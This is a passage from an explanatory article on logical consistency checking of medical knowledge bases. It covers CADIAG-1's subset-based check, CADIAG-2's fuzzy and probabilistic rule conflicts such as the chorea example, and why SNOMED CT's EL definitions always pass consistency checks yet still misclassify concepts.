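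The translation is too weak for checking consistency because it drops every "not". Both oc and fc mean that the finding proves the disease. They differ on whether the disease can occur without the finding, and the translation leaves out the part of fc that allows this. As a result, "crystals oc gout" entails "crystals fc gout", although no expert could mean both. An fn relationship gets no formula, so it can never contradict anything.

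Restoring the missing halves creates a worse problem, because every fn relationship would then be a contradiction by itself, including the sensible one about the sedimentation rate. For a single patient, "it is not the case that if F then D" is true only if the patient has F without D, and "it is not the case that if D then F" is true only if the patient has D without F. An fn relationship would assert both, which no patient can satisfy.

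Even relationships with no "not" in them can clash unnoticed. Suppose a knowledge base has these three entries about a test result P and two diseases, Q and R:

1. P oc Q: the test is positive in exactly the patients with Q.
2. Q ex R: nobody has both Q and R.
3. P oc R: the test is positive in exactly the patients with R.

A patient with a positive test would have Q by the first entry and R by the third, but the second rules out having both. A patient with Q or R would have a positive test, which leads to the same contradiction. The entries therefore cannot all be true of anyone who has a positive test, Q or R. A patient with none of these satisfies all three entries, because their conditions are not met. The propositional check finds this case and reports that the entries are consistent.

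Adding "for every patient" to each statement does not help, because the entries are then true of a population in which nobody has P, Q or R.

### Requiring that patients exist

Moser and Adlassnig traced the failure to the idea that a relationship describes one patient. If crystals prove gout but gout also occurs without crystals, there must be patients with crystals, all of whom have gout, and other patients who have gout but no crystals. No single patient can belong to both groups, so Moser and Adlassnig formalized each relationship as a statement about a population and required the relevant groups of patients to exist. In the table, F is the first item and D the second, ∀x means "for every patient x", ∃x means "there is a patient x such that", and the arrow means "if ... then".

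| Type | First translation | Final formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| oc | F → D and D → F | ∀x (F(x) → D(x)) and ∀x (D(x) → F(x)) and ∃x F(x) |
| on | D → F | ∀x (D(x) → F(x)) and ∃x D(x) and ∃x (F(x) and not D(x)) |
| fc | F → D | ∀x (F(x) → D(x)) and ∃x F(x) and ∃x (D(x) and not F(x)) |
| ex | F → not D | ∀x (F(x) → not D(x)) and ∃x F(x) and ∃x D(x) |
| fn | none | ∃x (F(x) and D(x)) and ∃x (F(x) and not D(x)) and ∃x (D(x) and not F(x)) |

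With the final formulas, the entry "P oc Q" includes the claim that some patient has P. This patient must also have Q and R, which the second entry rules out, so the three entries are now inconsistent. An oc and an fc relationship between the same two items also contradict each other, as they should.

The requirement is reasonable for a diagnostic system, because an entry about a finding that nobody can have is useless. But a hospital would want more, because the requirement covers each item separately. Passing the check guarantees that the knowledge base allows for a patient with any one of its findings, but not for every combination of findings a doctor might enter. The two rules about drug A would still pass, since one patient can have the infection and another the allergy, unless someone added the entry "infection X fn allergy to A".

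### Reducing the check to subsets

A general theorem prover can decide whether formulas of this kind are consistent. However, it would first need every relationship in a standard form, which would turn the 50,000 relationships into more than 200,000 formulas. Moser and Adlassnig found a shorter way. They wrote F ⊑ D for "the patients with F are a non-empty subset of the patients with D" and expressed all five types in terms of this one relation:

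| Type | What it adds | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| oc | F ⊑ D and D ⊑ F | nothing |
| on | D ⊑ F | F ⊑ D |
| fc | F ⊑ D | D ⊑ F |
| ex | nothing | any group Z with Z ⊑ F and Z ⊑ D |
| fn | a new group Z with Z ⊑ F and Z ⊑ D | F ⊑ D and D ⊑ F |

To check consistency, the program first collects everything in the middle column. Next it adds everything that follows from two general facts: every group is a subset of itself, and if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Finally it looks for anything that the right-hand column forbids. The knowledge base is inconsistent if the program finds any such case, and consistent otherwise.

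The second step, computing the transitive closure, takes most of the time. A standard method, Warshall's algorithm, goes through the items one at a time. For each item B, it records that A is a subset of C whenever A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C. With n items, there are n choices for each of A, B and C, so the time grows at most with the cube of n. For 1,000 findings and diseases, that is on the order of a billion simple steps, whereas a truth table would be too large to compute.

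### What the theorems cover

To justify this shortcut, Moser and Adlassnig proved in their first theorem that the subset version has a model exactly when the formulas with "every" and "some" have one. The check therefore finds every contradiction and reports no false ones.

Two further theorems concern a faster variant of the check, for everyday use when an expert wants to add one entry to a knowledge base already known to be consistent. Instead of repeating the full check, the variant tests whether the existing entries entail the negation of the new one, using only items connected with the new entry. The second theorem shows that the variant and the full check agree on which knowledge bases are inconsistent. The third shows that, in a consistent knowledge base, the variant can derive every "is not a subset of" statement about named items that the entries entail. It can miss some conclusions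 of the form "there is some group that ..." when no particular group can be named, but testing a new entry between two named items does not depend on those conclusions.

The theorems take the formulas as given, so they do not show that the formulas express what the physicians meant. They also cover only the binary relationships, which made up most but not all of CADIAG-1's knowledge base.

The proof of the first theorem builds a population out of any objects that satisfy the subset statements, whether or not they are patients, just as whole numbers satisfied the drug A rules. The objects can be the findings and diseases themselves, plus one invented item for each fn relationship. In such a model, the "patient" who stands for gout has only gout and the findings that the knowledge base makes obligatory for it.

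### Seventeen contradictions in 50,000 entries

Moser and Adlassnig checked CADIAG-1 by imitating the way a knowledge base grows. Their program rebuilt its relationships one entry at a time. It could start with a set of entries certain to be consistent, such as any set that contains only fn relationships between different items. If an entry already followed from those in the new knowledge base, the program marked it as redundant. If its negation followed, the program listed the entry as inconsistent, together with the proof. Otherwise it added the entry.

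The first run found 17 inconsistencies and 530 redundant relationships. Four of the inconsistencies were clearly typing errors. The five relationship types make some redundancy likely, because "F on D" means the same as "D fc F", and the oc, ex and fn relationships mean the same in either direction. Either on or fc is logically unnecessary, but Moser and Adlassnig kept both because experts find them convenient.

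Seventeen inconsistencies in more than 50,000 entries is about one in 3,000. This low rate is weak evidence that the other entries were right, because an entry can only clash with entries that connect to it. If a finding and a disease appear in no other entry, the entry linking them is consistent with any of the five types, though at most one can be right. The program listed entries that clashed with what it had already accepted, so a different order could have changed both the list and the count.

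Moser and Adlassnig discuss three examples of conflict sets, each containing three entries that cannot all be true, although any two of them can be true together. Physicians had to decide which entry in each set to change.

#### The hip joint

The first example concerns coxarthrosis, which is arthrosis of the hip joint:

- "Hip joint affected" is obligatory for coxarthrosis (on).
- "Hip joint affected" is confirming for "any joint affected" (fc).
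- "Any joint affected" is facultative for coxarthrosis (fn).

The first two entries imply that every patient with coxarthrosis has an affected hip and therefore an affected joint. The third requires that some patient have coxarthrosis without an affected joint. The physicians replaced "fn" in the third entry with "on", which makes an affected joint obligatory for coxarthrosis.

The same pattern occurred several times, and Moser and Adlassnig trace it to a habit of clinical language. Physicians record the most specific sign they find. A doctor who sees a varicose ulcer writes "varicose ulcer", so colleagues who read "varicose veins" infer that there is no ulcer. In the knowledge base, "varicose veins" is the more general term, so a patient with a varicose ulcer also has varicose veins. The physicians had to accept that if a sign is obligatory for a disease, every more general term for that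 sign is obligatory too.

The repair removes the inconsistency from the knowledge base, but it does not change how doctors fill in records. After the repair, the absence of any affected joint rules out coxarthrosis. A doctor who enters "hip joint affected: yes" and, out of habit, "any joint affected: no" would give the program a contradictory record of a patient with an ordinary hip problem.

#### Clotting time

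Hemophilia slows the clotting of blood and can damage the joints. The knowledge base had three entries about this joint damage, called arthropathy:

- "Increased clotting time" is obligatory for arthropathy with hemophilia (on).
- "Highly increased clotting time" occurs in some of these patients (fn).
- "Increased" and "highly increased" exclude each other (ex).

The second entry requires that some patient have both the arthropathy and a highly increased clotting time. By the first entry, this patient's clotting time is also "increased", which contradicts the third.

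This inconsistency came from wording rather than a medical error. The entries used "increased" in two senses, once for anything above normal and once for a middle range below "highly increased". Moser and Adlassnig note that no general rule decides between the two. The team chose the first sense, so "highly increased" now implies "increased", and they treated "highly decreased" and "decreased" the same way. If they had chosen the second sense, they could have kept the exclusion and changed the first entry to fn, which would also have been consistent.

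A choice like this affects far more than one disease, because CADIAG-1 used these categories for many laboratory findings. After the change, anyone who enters a result has to know that a highly increased value also counts as increased.

### Copper in Wilson's disease

The third example is the most revealing, because current medical guidance contradicts the explanation that accompanies it. Wilson's disease is an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot pass enough copper into the bile. Copper accumulates, mainly in the liver and the brain. Without treatment the disease is always fatal, as a guideline of the European Association for the Study of the Liver, EASL (2012), points out. CADIAG-1 had these entries:

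- "Normal copper in urine" is obligatory for Wilson's disease (on).
- "Highly increased copper in urine" occurs in some patients with Wilson's disease (fn).
- "Normal" and "highly increased" exclude each other (ex).

The second entry requires that there be a patient with Wilson's disease and highly increased copper, but the first implies that the same patient's copper is normal. The physicians weakened the first entry from on to fn. According to Moser and Adlassnig, the original entry described the typical patient, whose urinary copper is normal, while increased or highly increased levels occur in "rare clinical cases".

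Doctors are now taught nearly the reverse. In *A multidisciplinary approach to the diagnosis and management of Wilson disease*, the 2022 guidance of the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, Schilsky, Roberts and colleagues give more than 100 micrograms of copper in a day's urine as the conventional cutoff for diagnosing patients with symptoms. This cutoff may miss 16 to 23 percent of people with the disease, so roughly four in five exceed it. They consider 40 micrograms, the upper limit of normal in some laboratories, a better cutoff. EASL lists a result above the higher cutoff as the typical finding and a normal result as a false negative, which may occur when urine is collected incorrectly or in children without liver disease. The European guideline of 2025 makes urinary copper part of the first step in diagnosis, according to the translated recommendations in Fang and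 Wang (2025), *An excerpt of EASL-ERN clinical practice guidelines on Wilson’s disease (2025 edition)*.

The consistency check caught a dangerous entry. The entry made normal copper obligatory for Wilson's disease, so it would have ruled out the disease in anyone whose copper was not normal, including most of the people who have it. The check exposed the error only because someone had also entered, correctly, that highly increased copper occurs in the disease. If that person had believed that high copper excludes Wilson's disease and entered ex instead of fn, the program would have accepted all three entries as consistent.

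The repaired entries are also correct by current guidance. Some patients with Wilson's disease have normal urinary copper and others have high levels. Both results also occur in people without the disease, since Schilsky and colleagues report levels of 100 to 200 micrograms in certain other chronic liver diseases. The error was about which result is typical, and the knowledge base no longer records that. An fn relationship means that a finding and a disease sometimes occur together and sometimes do not. A physician who thinks high copper is a rare exception in Wilson's disease would enter fn for both copper levels, and so would one who thinks it is the rule. Swapping "normal" and "highly increased" in the repaired entries produces the same three entries. A consistency check therefore cannot distinguish between the two physicians' views, because both lead to the same knowledge base.

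The loss matters for diagnosis because a high copper level is one of the main reasons to suspect Wilson's disease, and the repaired entries treat it the same as a normal one. The successor system, CADIAG-2, used fuzzy logic so that relationships could hold to a degree.

The logic also doesn't set the upper limit of "normal". A patient who excretes 60 micrograms a day has a normal level in a hospital that sets the limit at 100 and an increased level in one that sets it at 40. The entries are consistent in both hospitals, although they apply to different patients in each.

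The physicians and computer scientists discussed each of the 17 inconsistencies at length and eventually removed them all. Moser and Adlassnig do not report whether the changes improved any diagnoses. They consider whether the knowledge base fits the medical domain to be "outside the realm of consistency checking" unless someone formalizes the domain too. For urinary copper, that would mean adding the statement that most patients with Wilson's disease excrete too much of it, but none of the five relationship types can express "most".

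## CADIAG-2: inconsistent rules in a system that diagnosed well

CADIAG-2, the successor to CADIAG-1, can express "most" because it attaches numbers between 0 and 1 to its relationships. It also grades findings from 0 to 1. *Formal approaches to rule-based systems in medicine* (Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of fever. A patient above 38.5 °C has fever to degree 1, one below 37.5 °C has it to degree 0, and one at 37.8 °C might have it to degree 0.3. For a disease, the degree expresses certainty, from 0 (certainly absent) to 1 (certainly present).

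CADIAG-2 was 90 percent accurate in a test on 470 patients, published in 1985. Twenty-five years later, logicians proved that its rules contradict one another.

### Two numbers for each rule

The strength of confirmation is the share of patients with a finding who have the disease. The frequency of occurrence is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. Because findings come in degrees, a patient can count partially. If F(p) and D(p) are the degrees to which finding F and disease D apply to patient p, and Σ adds up the values for all patients, the definitions are:

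strength of confirmation = Σ min(F(p), D(p)) / Σ F(p)

frequency of occurrence = Σ min(F(p), D(p)) / Σ D(p)

Suppose four patients have fever to the degrees 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and influenza to the degrees 1, 1, 0 and 1. The smaller of each patient's two degrees are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.5. The fever degrees add up to 2 and the influenza degrees to 3. The strength of confirmation is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the frequency of occurrence is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

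*On the Classical Content of Monadic G~*, by Ciabattoni and Rusnok, gives a CADIAG-2 rule that links a strongly reduced number of blood platelets to the autoimmune disease lupus, with strength 0.3 and frequency 0.5. The correct strength depends on the patient population. A value of 0.3 may be right for a rheumatology clinic but far too high for a cancer ward, where chemotherapy often lowers the platelet count.

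The Vienna database held too few patients to calculate all these numbers. The developers estimated most of them by other means, including physicians' clinical experience and books.

With such numbers, a physician could enter a frequency of 0.8 for highly increased copper in Wilson's disease and 0.1 for normal copper. A colleague who believed that normal copper was typical would swap the two. Both pairs are consistent, so a consistency check still cannot show who is right.

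### How the engine combines degrees

CADIAG-2's inference engine applies the rules one at a time, in no fixed order, until nothing changes. A rule gives the disease the smaller of the rule's strength and the finding's degree. If several rules give the same disease different values, the engine keeps the largest.

In an example from Ciabattoni and colleagues, a patient has pain when taking the first steps in the morning and has had an operation to cut and realign a bone near a joint. One rule links the pain to primary osteoarthritis with strength 0.4, and another links the operation to it with strength 0.2. Both findings are fully present (degree 1), so the rules give min(1, 0.4) = 0.4 and min(1, 0.2) = 0.2, and the engine reports the larger value, 0.4, for osteoarthritis. If the pain were present only to degree 0.3, the result would be 0.3.

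Zero is an exception. Some rules set a disease to 0 because a finding excludes it or a necessary finding is absent. The engine treats 0 as a certainty, so it overrides every value below 1. If one rule gives 0 and another gives 1, the program stops with an error message. It reports no other kind of conflict.

These operations do not follow from probability theory. Suppose half of the patients with a finding have disease B, and half of the patients with B have disease C. The engine gives C the value 0.5. But the share of patients with the finding who have C could be anything from 0 to 1, because patients with both the finding and B may differ from other patients with B. Picado Muiño concludes in *The (Probabilistic) Logical Content of CADIAG2* that the system performs reasonably well but that how it does so is "far from clear". Perhaps the exact values matter little as long as the right disease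 is near the top of the list.

Picado Muiño also points out that the result can depend on the order in which the rules are applied. Suppose one rule gives disease B the value 0.4, a second excludes B, and a third passes B's value on to disease C. If the engine applies them in that order, B is at 0 before it can affect C. If the engine applies the third rule before the second, C keeps a value of up to 0.4 based on a disease the patient does not have.

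### Translating the rules into fuzzy logic

In 2010, Ciabattoni and Rusnok checked most of the knowledge base, which by then held 21,470 rules. Like Moser and Adlassnig, who had checked CADIAG-1, they read each rule as a statement about a population. The rules are consistent only if some population has all the strengths and frequencies they list.

They translated the rules into a fuzzy logic, meaning one in which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In this logic, a version of Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" the larger, as in CADIAG-2's engine. "If F then D" is fully true of a patient exactly when D's degree is at least as high as F's. CADIAG-1's five relationship types reappear as special cases of the two numbers:

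| Strength | Frequency | Type in CADIAG-1 | What the formula requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | ex | No patient has both F and D to any degree. Some patient has F, and some patient has D. |
| 1 | 1 | oc | Every patient has F and D to the same degree. Some patient has F. |
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | fc | Every patient has D at least as much as F. Some patient has F, and some patient has D more than F. |
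| between 0 and 1 | 1 | on | Every patient has F at least as much as D. Some patient has D, and some patient has F more than D. |
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | fn | Some patient has both, some patient has F more than D, and some patient has D more than F. |

The formulas record only whether a number is 0, 1 or in between, so strengths of 0.01 and 0.99 produce the same formula. Ciabattoni and Rusnok deliberately left out the exact values. In CADIAG-2, a value between 0 and 1 is provisional because another rule may raise it, so they did not count two different values for one diagnosis as an error.

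CADIAG-2's fuzzy logic created a problem that CADIAG-1 did not have. No program can decide in every case whether a set of fuzzy formulas is consistent, even if the formulas only ascribe properties to single patients. Ciabattoni and Rusnok proved that most of CADIAG-2's rules avoid this problem, because their fuzzy formulas have a model exactly when they have a classical one, in which every degree is 0 or 1.

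The proof turns a fuzzy population into a classical one by rounding every degree above 0 up to 1. Rounding preserves the requirement that nobody have both F and D to any degree, and the requirement that everyone have D at least as much as F. But it can break the requirement that some patient have F more than D, since a patient with F at 0.8 and D at 0.3 ends up with both at 1. For rules that link two single items, the proof therefore adds a copy of this patient in which only items above 0.3 count as present. The copy has F but not D, and it breaks none of the other rules.

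Existing programs for classical logic could then check the formulas. Prover9 searches for a proof that statements contradict one another, and Mace4 searches for a model. The full set of formulas was too large for Prover9, so Ciabattoni and Rusnok gave it one finding or disease at a time, with the rules in its neighborhood.

They ran the check on two overlapping parts of the knowledge base. In the 21,407 rules that link two single items, they found ten groups of rules that cannot all be true together. (Ciabattoni and colleagues later gave the number as eleven.) The other part included most of the compound rules, whose conditions combine several findings, but for this run they used weakened formulas. They found only one inconsistent group, which was among the ten, and Mace4 found a model for all the remaining formulas.

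According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, the complete knowledge base had not yet been checked in 2012. Few rules are compound, but some have conditions of the form "at least n of these m findings". Written out in full, one such condition can have up to 30 million alternatives.

### Chorea and rheumatic fever

The group found in both runs concerns chorea minor, a disorder of involuntary movements. It is one of the main signs of rheumatic fever, an inflammatory disease that can follow a streptococcal throat infection. CADIAG-2 had these rules:

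- Chorea minor excludes reactive arthritis (strength 0, frequency 0).
- Without reactive arthritis, there is no rheumatic fever (strength 0.001, frequency 1).
- Chorea minor points to rheumatic fever (strength 0.99, frequency 0.01).

The last rule requires that some patient have both chorea and rheumatic fever. Everyone with rheumatic fever has reactive arthritis, so this patient has it too. But chorea excludes reactive arthritis, so no such patient can exist.

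When a doctor enters chorea as fully present, the engine sets reactive arthritis to 0 and therefore rheumatic fever to 0. The chorea rule gives rheumatic fever a value of 0.99, but the 0 overrides it. CADIAG-2 rules out the disease that the symptom most strongly suggests, without showing an error message. If the developers had entered a strength of 1 instead of 0.99, the program would have stopped and exposed the conflict. The result would also change sharply if the system allowed chorea to be graded. The exclusion rule applies only to findings that are fully present, so a patient with chorea at 0.9 would get rheumatic fever at 0.9.

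The physicians whom Ciabattoni and Rusnok consulted could not confirm the rule that chorea excludes reactive arthritis, and they considered the other rule's strength of 0.99 too high. Both rules therefore had to be corrected or deleted. Deleting the exclusion rule would remove the contradiction, but lowering the other rule's strength alone would not, because any strength above 0 requires a patient with both chorea and rheumatic fever.

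The physicians apparently did not object to the remaining rule, that rheumatic fever never occurs without reactive arthritis. Yet in some patients chorea is the only sign of rheumatic fever. Removing the exclusion rule would make the rules consistent, but if a doctor then entered that such a patient had no reactive arthritis, the engine would still wrongly rule out rheumatic fever.

Another of the ten groups did far less damage. Ciabattoni and Rusnok identify its items only by code, so call the finding A and the two diseases B and C:

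- A confirms B with strength 1.
- B confirms C with strength 1.
- A confirms C with strength 0.1.

The rules with strength 1 imply that every patient has B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, and therefore C at least as much as A. The rule with strength 0.1 contradicts this because it requires some patient to have A more than C. The physicians judged that 0.1 should have been 1, and it was very likely a typing error. The error normally doesn't show in the engine's results because, if A is fully present, C gets 1 through B and 0.1 directly, and the engine keeps the 1.

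### What the theorem rules out

Ciabattoni and Rusnok proved that if some set of patients matches all of CADIAG-2's numbers, then the translated formulas have a model. The formulas for each of the ten groups have no model, so no set of patients can match all the numbers in a group, and at least one number in each group is wrong.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose two rules link the same finding to the same disease, one with a strength of 0.2 and the other with 0.4. No population can fit both rules, because the share of patients with the finding who have the disease is a single number. But both rules translate into the same formula, which has a model. So the model that Mace4 found for the remaining formulas does not prove that any population fits the numbers. Even if one did, it might not resemble the patients the hospital uses the system for.

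### Reading the strengths as probabilities

A stricter check has to use the rules' numerical strengths. Klinov, Parsia and Picado-Muiño (2010), in *The Consistency of the CADIAG-2 Knowledge Base*, treated each strength as a conditional probability. The lupus rule becomes P(lupus | few platelets) = 0.3, meaning 30 percent of patients with few platelets have lupus. The rules are consistent if a single assignment of probabilities can satisfy them all.

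The typing error shows how this works. The rules about A, B and C become:

P(B|A) = 1, P(C|B) = 1, P(C|A) = 0.1

If 100 patients have A, all 100 have B. Everyone with B has C, so all 100 also have C. But the last equation implies that only 10 of them do.

A computer reaches the same result by listing the eight kinds of patient that three items allow. P(B|A) = 1 leaves no patients with A but not B, and P(C|B) = 1 leaves none with B but not C. Four kinds remain: patients with all three items, with only B and C, with only C, and with none. Patients with A can only be of the kind that has all three. If x is their share of the population, P(C|A) = 0.1 requires

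x = 0.1 × x,

which is true only if x = 0. The three equations can hold together only if nobody has A.

For a real knowledge base, the list is too long to write out. CADIAG-2 has 1,781 symptoms and 342 diagnoses, which gives 2^2123 combinations, a number with 640 digits. Klinov and Parsia's program Pronto, described in *Implementing an Efficient SAT Solver for a Probabilistic Description Logic*, avoids writing out the list. If such a system of equations has a solution, it has one in which only a few kinds of patient have a share above zero. Pronto therefore starts with a small selection of kinds and adds others only when they bring it closer to a solution. If it runs out of useful additions without finding a solution, none exists.

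Pronto could handle about 1,000 probabilistic statements at once, but CADIAG-2 had more than 18,000 rules linking two single items. Klinov and colleagues therefore split the rules into fragments and proved that their method of splitting misses no conflict. They found many conflict sets and called the knowledge base "highly unsatisfiable". They also computed all the conflict sets for a slightly relaxed version of the knowledge base.

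Unsurprisingly, this check found more inconsistencies. If the strength from A to B were 0.9 instead of 1, 90 of every 100 patients with A would have B and therefore C, so P(C|A) would have to be at least 0.9 and could not be 0.1. These rules are consistent under the fuzzy translation, which does not distinguish 0.9 from 0.1. A population with four kinds of patient satisfies the translated rules: some with all three items, some with only A, some with only B and C, and some with only C.

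### When the same rules are consistent

Whether x = 0 counts as a contradiction depends on the definitions used. Klinov and Parsia count a conditional statement as satisfied if nobody meets its condition. Under their definition, the group with the typing error is consistent by itself, because it is true of a population without A. In *A probabilistic interpretation of the medical expert system CADIAG-2*, Picado Muiño requires every condition to have a probability above 0, which makes the group inconsistent. Moser and Adlassnig had faced the same choice with CADIAG-1, where they added a requirement that patients exist.

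Another option is to read each strength as a minimum, so that 0.1 means "at least 10 percent". This is close to how the engine works, since a higher value replaces a lower one. Picado Muiño notes that this reading makes consistency trivial as long as no item appears both with and without "not". A population in which every patient has every finding and every disease then satisfies all the rules.

The verdict on three sets of rules changes with the reading:

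| Reading of the strengths | A, B and C with 1, 1 and 0.1 | A, B and C with 0.9, 1 and 0.1 | Chorea rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzy translation: only 0, 1 or in between | inconsistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| Exact probabilities, every condition occurs | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Exact probabilities, a condition may never occur | consistent | consistent | consistent |
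| Minimum probabilities, every condition occurs | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |

The medical content is the same in every row, so anyone who reports that a weighted rule base is consistent also has to explain what the weights mean. CADIAG-2's developers had not settled that. The formulas define a strength as a share of patients, but most of the numbers were physicians' estimates, and the engine combines them as if they were degrees of membership in a fuzzy set.

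The chorea rules are inconsistent under every reading that requires patients with chorea to exist. Their conflict comes from two absolute rules and a strength above zero, so it hardly depends on the weights. An expert could defend the other sets of rules by choosing a reading that makes them consistent, but that would not make 0.1 the right number.

### Ninety percent accuracy

The 90 percent accuracy figure comes from a study by Adlassnig and colleagues, which Ciabattoni and Rusnok cite. The study compared CADIAG-2's results with physicians' diagnoses for 470 patients with rheumatic or digestive diseases. The figure is an overall one for confirming diagnoses and generating hypotheses.

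The contradictions did not spoil every diagnosis, because CADIAG-2's engine "does not explode", as Picado Muiño remarks. It applies each rule separately, keeps one value for each disease and discards the others. A contradiction can therefore affect only the patients whose findings trigger the rules involved, and any conclusions that depend on those rules.

Such patients may be rare. If a conflict affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 470 has about a 62 percent chance (0.999^470) of including none of them. Even if the sample had included one patient with chorea and the engine had wrongly ruled out rheumatic fever, the accuracy would have changed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

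The 1985 test and the 2010 checks may also have used different versions of the rules, so some of the conflicts may not yet have existed when the developers tested the system. Even publications from around 2010 give different sizes for the knowledge base. Ciabattoni and Rusnok count 21,470 rules, while Picado Muiño gives about 50,000 in one paper and about 40,000 in another.

The figure is good evidence that CADIAG-2's diagnoses usually matched those of physicians for the kinds of patients in the sample. It is much weaker evidence about any particular rule, since the knowledge base had about 45 rules for every patient tested. It also does not show how often the physicians were right, and a blinded evaluation by independent experts would have been a harder test. Because the figure includes hypotheses, it may count as successes some cases in which the correct disease was only one of several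 suggestions.

The repairs would barely change accuracy on a sample like this. Correcting the typing error would leave almost every diagnosis unchanged, because the engine already ignored the wrong number. Repairing the chorea rules could greatly help a patient with rheumatic fever, but only a test that included patients with chorea could detect the improvement.

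## SNOMED CT: a medical terminology that passes its logic check and still contains errors

The experts behind CADIAG-1 and CADIAG-2 could state that a finding never occurs with a disease. SNOMED CT, a far larger medical knowledge base, uses a logic whose basic form cannot express "never". Statements in that basic form always pass a consistency check, even if they place the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, as SNOMED CT once did.

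SNOMED CT is a medical terminology, a list of coded concepts that lets different hospitals record the same diagnosis or procedure in the same way. In December 2025 it had more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). Over 80 countries use it for patient records and, increasingly, for decision support. SNOMED International maintains it, and member countries can add their own extensions.

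Many of the relationships are is-a links, which place a concept under a broader one. For example, pneumonia is a lung disease, so a search for patients with lung disease should also return those whose records mention only pneumonia. SNOMED CT gives no advice, but an alert written for "lung disease" identifies the right patients only if the is-a links are correct.

### How a reasoner sorts the concepts

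Authors write definitions, and a program called a reasoner uses them to work out which concepts fall under which, so authors do not enter every is-a link by hand. The definitions are in a description logic, a language for defining concepts that is weaker than full first-order logic and easier to compute with. SNOMED CT uses a logic based on EL, a particularly simple description logic. In EL, an author can name concepts, join them with "and", and require a relationship to at least one thing of some kind. The author can then state that every instance of a concept C is also an instance of a concept D, or that C and D are equivalent.

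Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues (2008), in *SNOMED reaching its adolescence*, give an example about the femur, the thigh bone. In plain words, the statements are:

1. A fracture of the femur is a fracture located in some femur structure.
2. A fracture of the neck of the femur is a fracture located in some neck-of-femur structure.
3. Every neck-of-femur structure is a femur structure.

Take any fracture of the neck of the femur. By statement 2, it is a fracture located in a neck-of-femur structure, which by statement 3 is a femur structure. It therefore meets the whole definition in statement 1, and the reasoner adds the link "fracture of the neck of the femur is a fracture of the femur". In the notation of description logic, where ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "some" and ⊑ means "falls under", the inference is:

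Fracture ⊓ ∃site.NeckOfFemur ⊑ Fracture ⊓ ∃site.Femur

SNOMED CT uses the odd phrase "femur structure" because of how it handles parts of the body. According to SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, which follows the editorial rules of January 2026, "heart structure" covers both the entire heart and its parts, such as a valve. The site of a disorder is usually a "structure" because a liver disease, for example, need not affect the entire liver.

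The reasoner could not have made the inference if statement 1 had been only a partial description of a femur fracture. In SNOMED CT, a concept with an incomplete definition is labeled "primitive", and nothing falls under a primitive concept unless other statements put it there. Schulz and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all concepts were primitive. One primitive concept, "cessation of sedation", had no connection to "sedation".

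### Why the consistency check cannot fail

A hypothetical world contains only one object, which belongs to every concept, so it is a femur, a fracture and a case of asthma at once. It also has every relationship to itself, so it is located in itself and is part of itself.

Any EL statement of the form "every C is a D" is true in the one-object world. EL builds D, however long, only from names, "and", and relationships to some thing of a given kind. The object fits every name. If it fits two descriptions, it fits them joined by "and". If it fits a description, it also has every relationship to something that fits that description, namely itself. The object therefore fits D, whatever D is, so the one-object world is a model of the entire set of statements.

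This is why *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* (2019) calls the consistency problem for EL trivial. If someone added "every liver is a case of asthma", the check would still succeed. Moser and Adlassnig's solution for CADIAG-1, requiring that patients of each kind exist, would not help, because the one object is already an example of every concept. A statement and its reverse do not contradict each other either. From "every A is a B" and "every B is an A", a reasoner infers that A and B are the same.

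*What is the abdomen?* (Brown, Gao and Clunie, 2021) explains that SNOMED International publishes its definitions in the EL profile of OWL 2, a standard language for terminologies. Unlike basic EL, this profile can express rules such as "whatever is located in a part is also located in the whole." The one-object world also satisfies such rules, because every relationship holds in it.

The profile also allows statements that the one-object world cannot satisfy. The most useful is a disjointness statement, which rules out anything belonging to both of two concepts. The definitions that Brown and colleagues print for the liver and its parts contain no disjointness statements. They use only "falls under", "is equivalent to", "and" and "some", so they would pass a consistency check even if they were wrong about the liver.

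### Diabetes as a disease of the abdomen

A better way to find errors is to read what the reasoner concludes. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Rector, Brandt and Schneider did this for a list of common diagnoses needed in two practical projects. They found that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there. It did not classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood.

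Most of the problems came from flawed patterns of definition that each affected many concepts, especially in anatomy. Rector and colleagues confirmed a cause by changing the suspect definition, rerunning the reasoner, and checking that the change had the intended effects and no others. The work took less than three person-months. They estimated that a small team could check the whole list thoroughly in under two years.

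SNOMED International's anatomy guide describes a case in which authors put a false statement into the hierarchy on purpose. The tissue around a kidney is not part of the kidney, but doctors consider an abscess there a kind of renal abscess. To get this result, the authors placed the tissue under "kidney structure":

1. A renal abscess is an abscess located in some kidney structure.
2. A perirenal abscess is an abscess located in some perirenal tissue.
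3. All perirenal tissue is a kidney structure.

The reasoner correctly concludes from these statements that a perirenal abscess is a renal abscess. But it also applies statement 3 to every other disorder of that tissue, so it would classify a tumor in the fat around the kidney as a tumor of the kidney. A hospital rule that lowered drug doses for anyone with a kidney disorder would then apply to a patient whose kidneys work normally. The guide acknowledges that the policy introduced "undesirable variation and arbitrariness" and says that future revisions are meant to remove it.

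The "structure" concepts can also lead to wrong classifications when every statement about anatomy is true. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a foot amputation, which the reasoner classifies as an amputation of the lower limb because a foot is a lower-limb structure. The inference about the femur has the same form. That form is correct for fractures, because a bone is fractured if any part of it is. But a patient can lose a foot without losing the whole leg, so the definition of a leg amputation has to refer to the entire limb.

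A conclusion that follows logically from defensible definitions can still be a bad basis for a decision rule. SNOMED International's *Concept Definition Issues* gives the example of an insect bite of the nose, which counts as a head injury because a bite is an injury and the nose is part of the head. A rule that recommended a brain scan after any head injury would recommend one for the bite.

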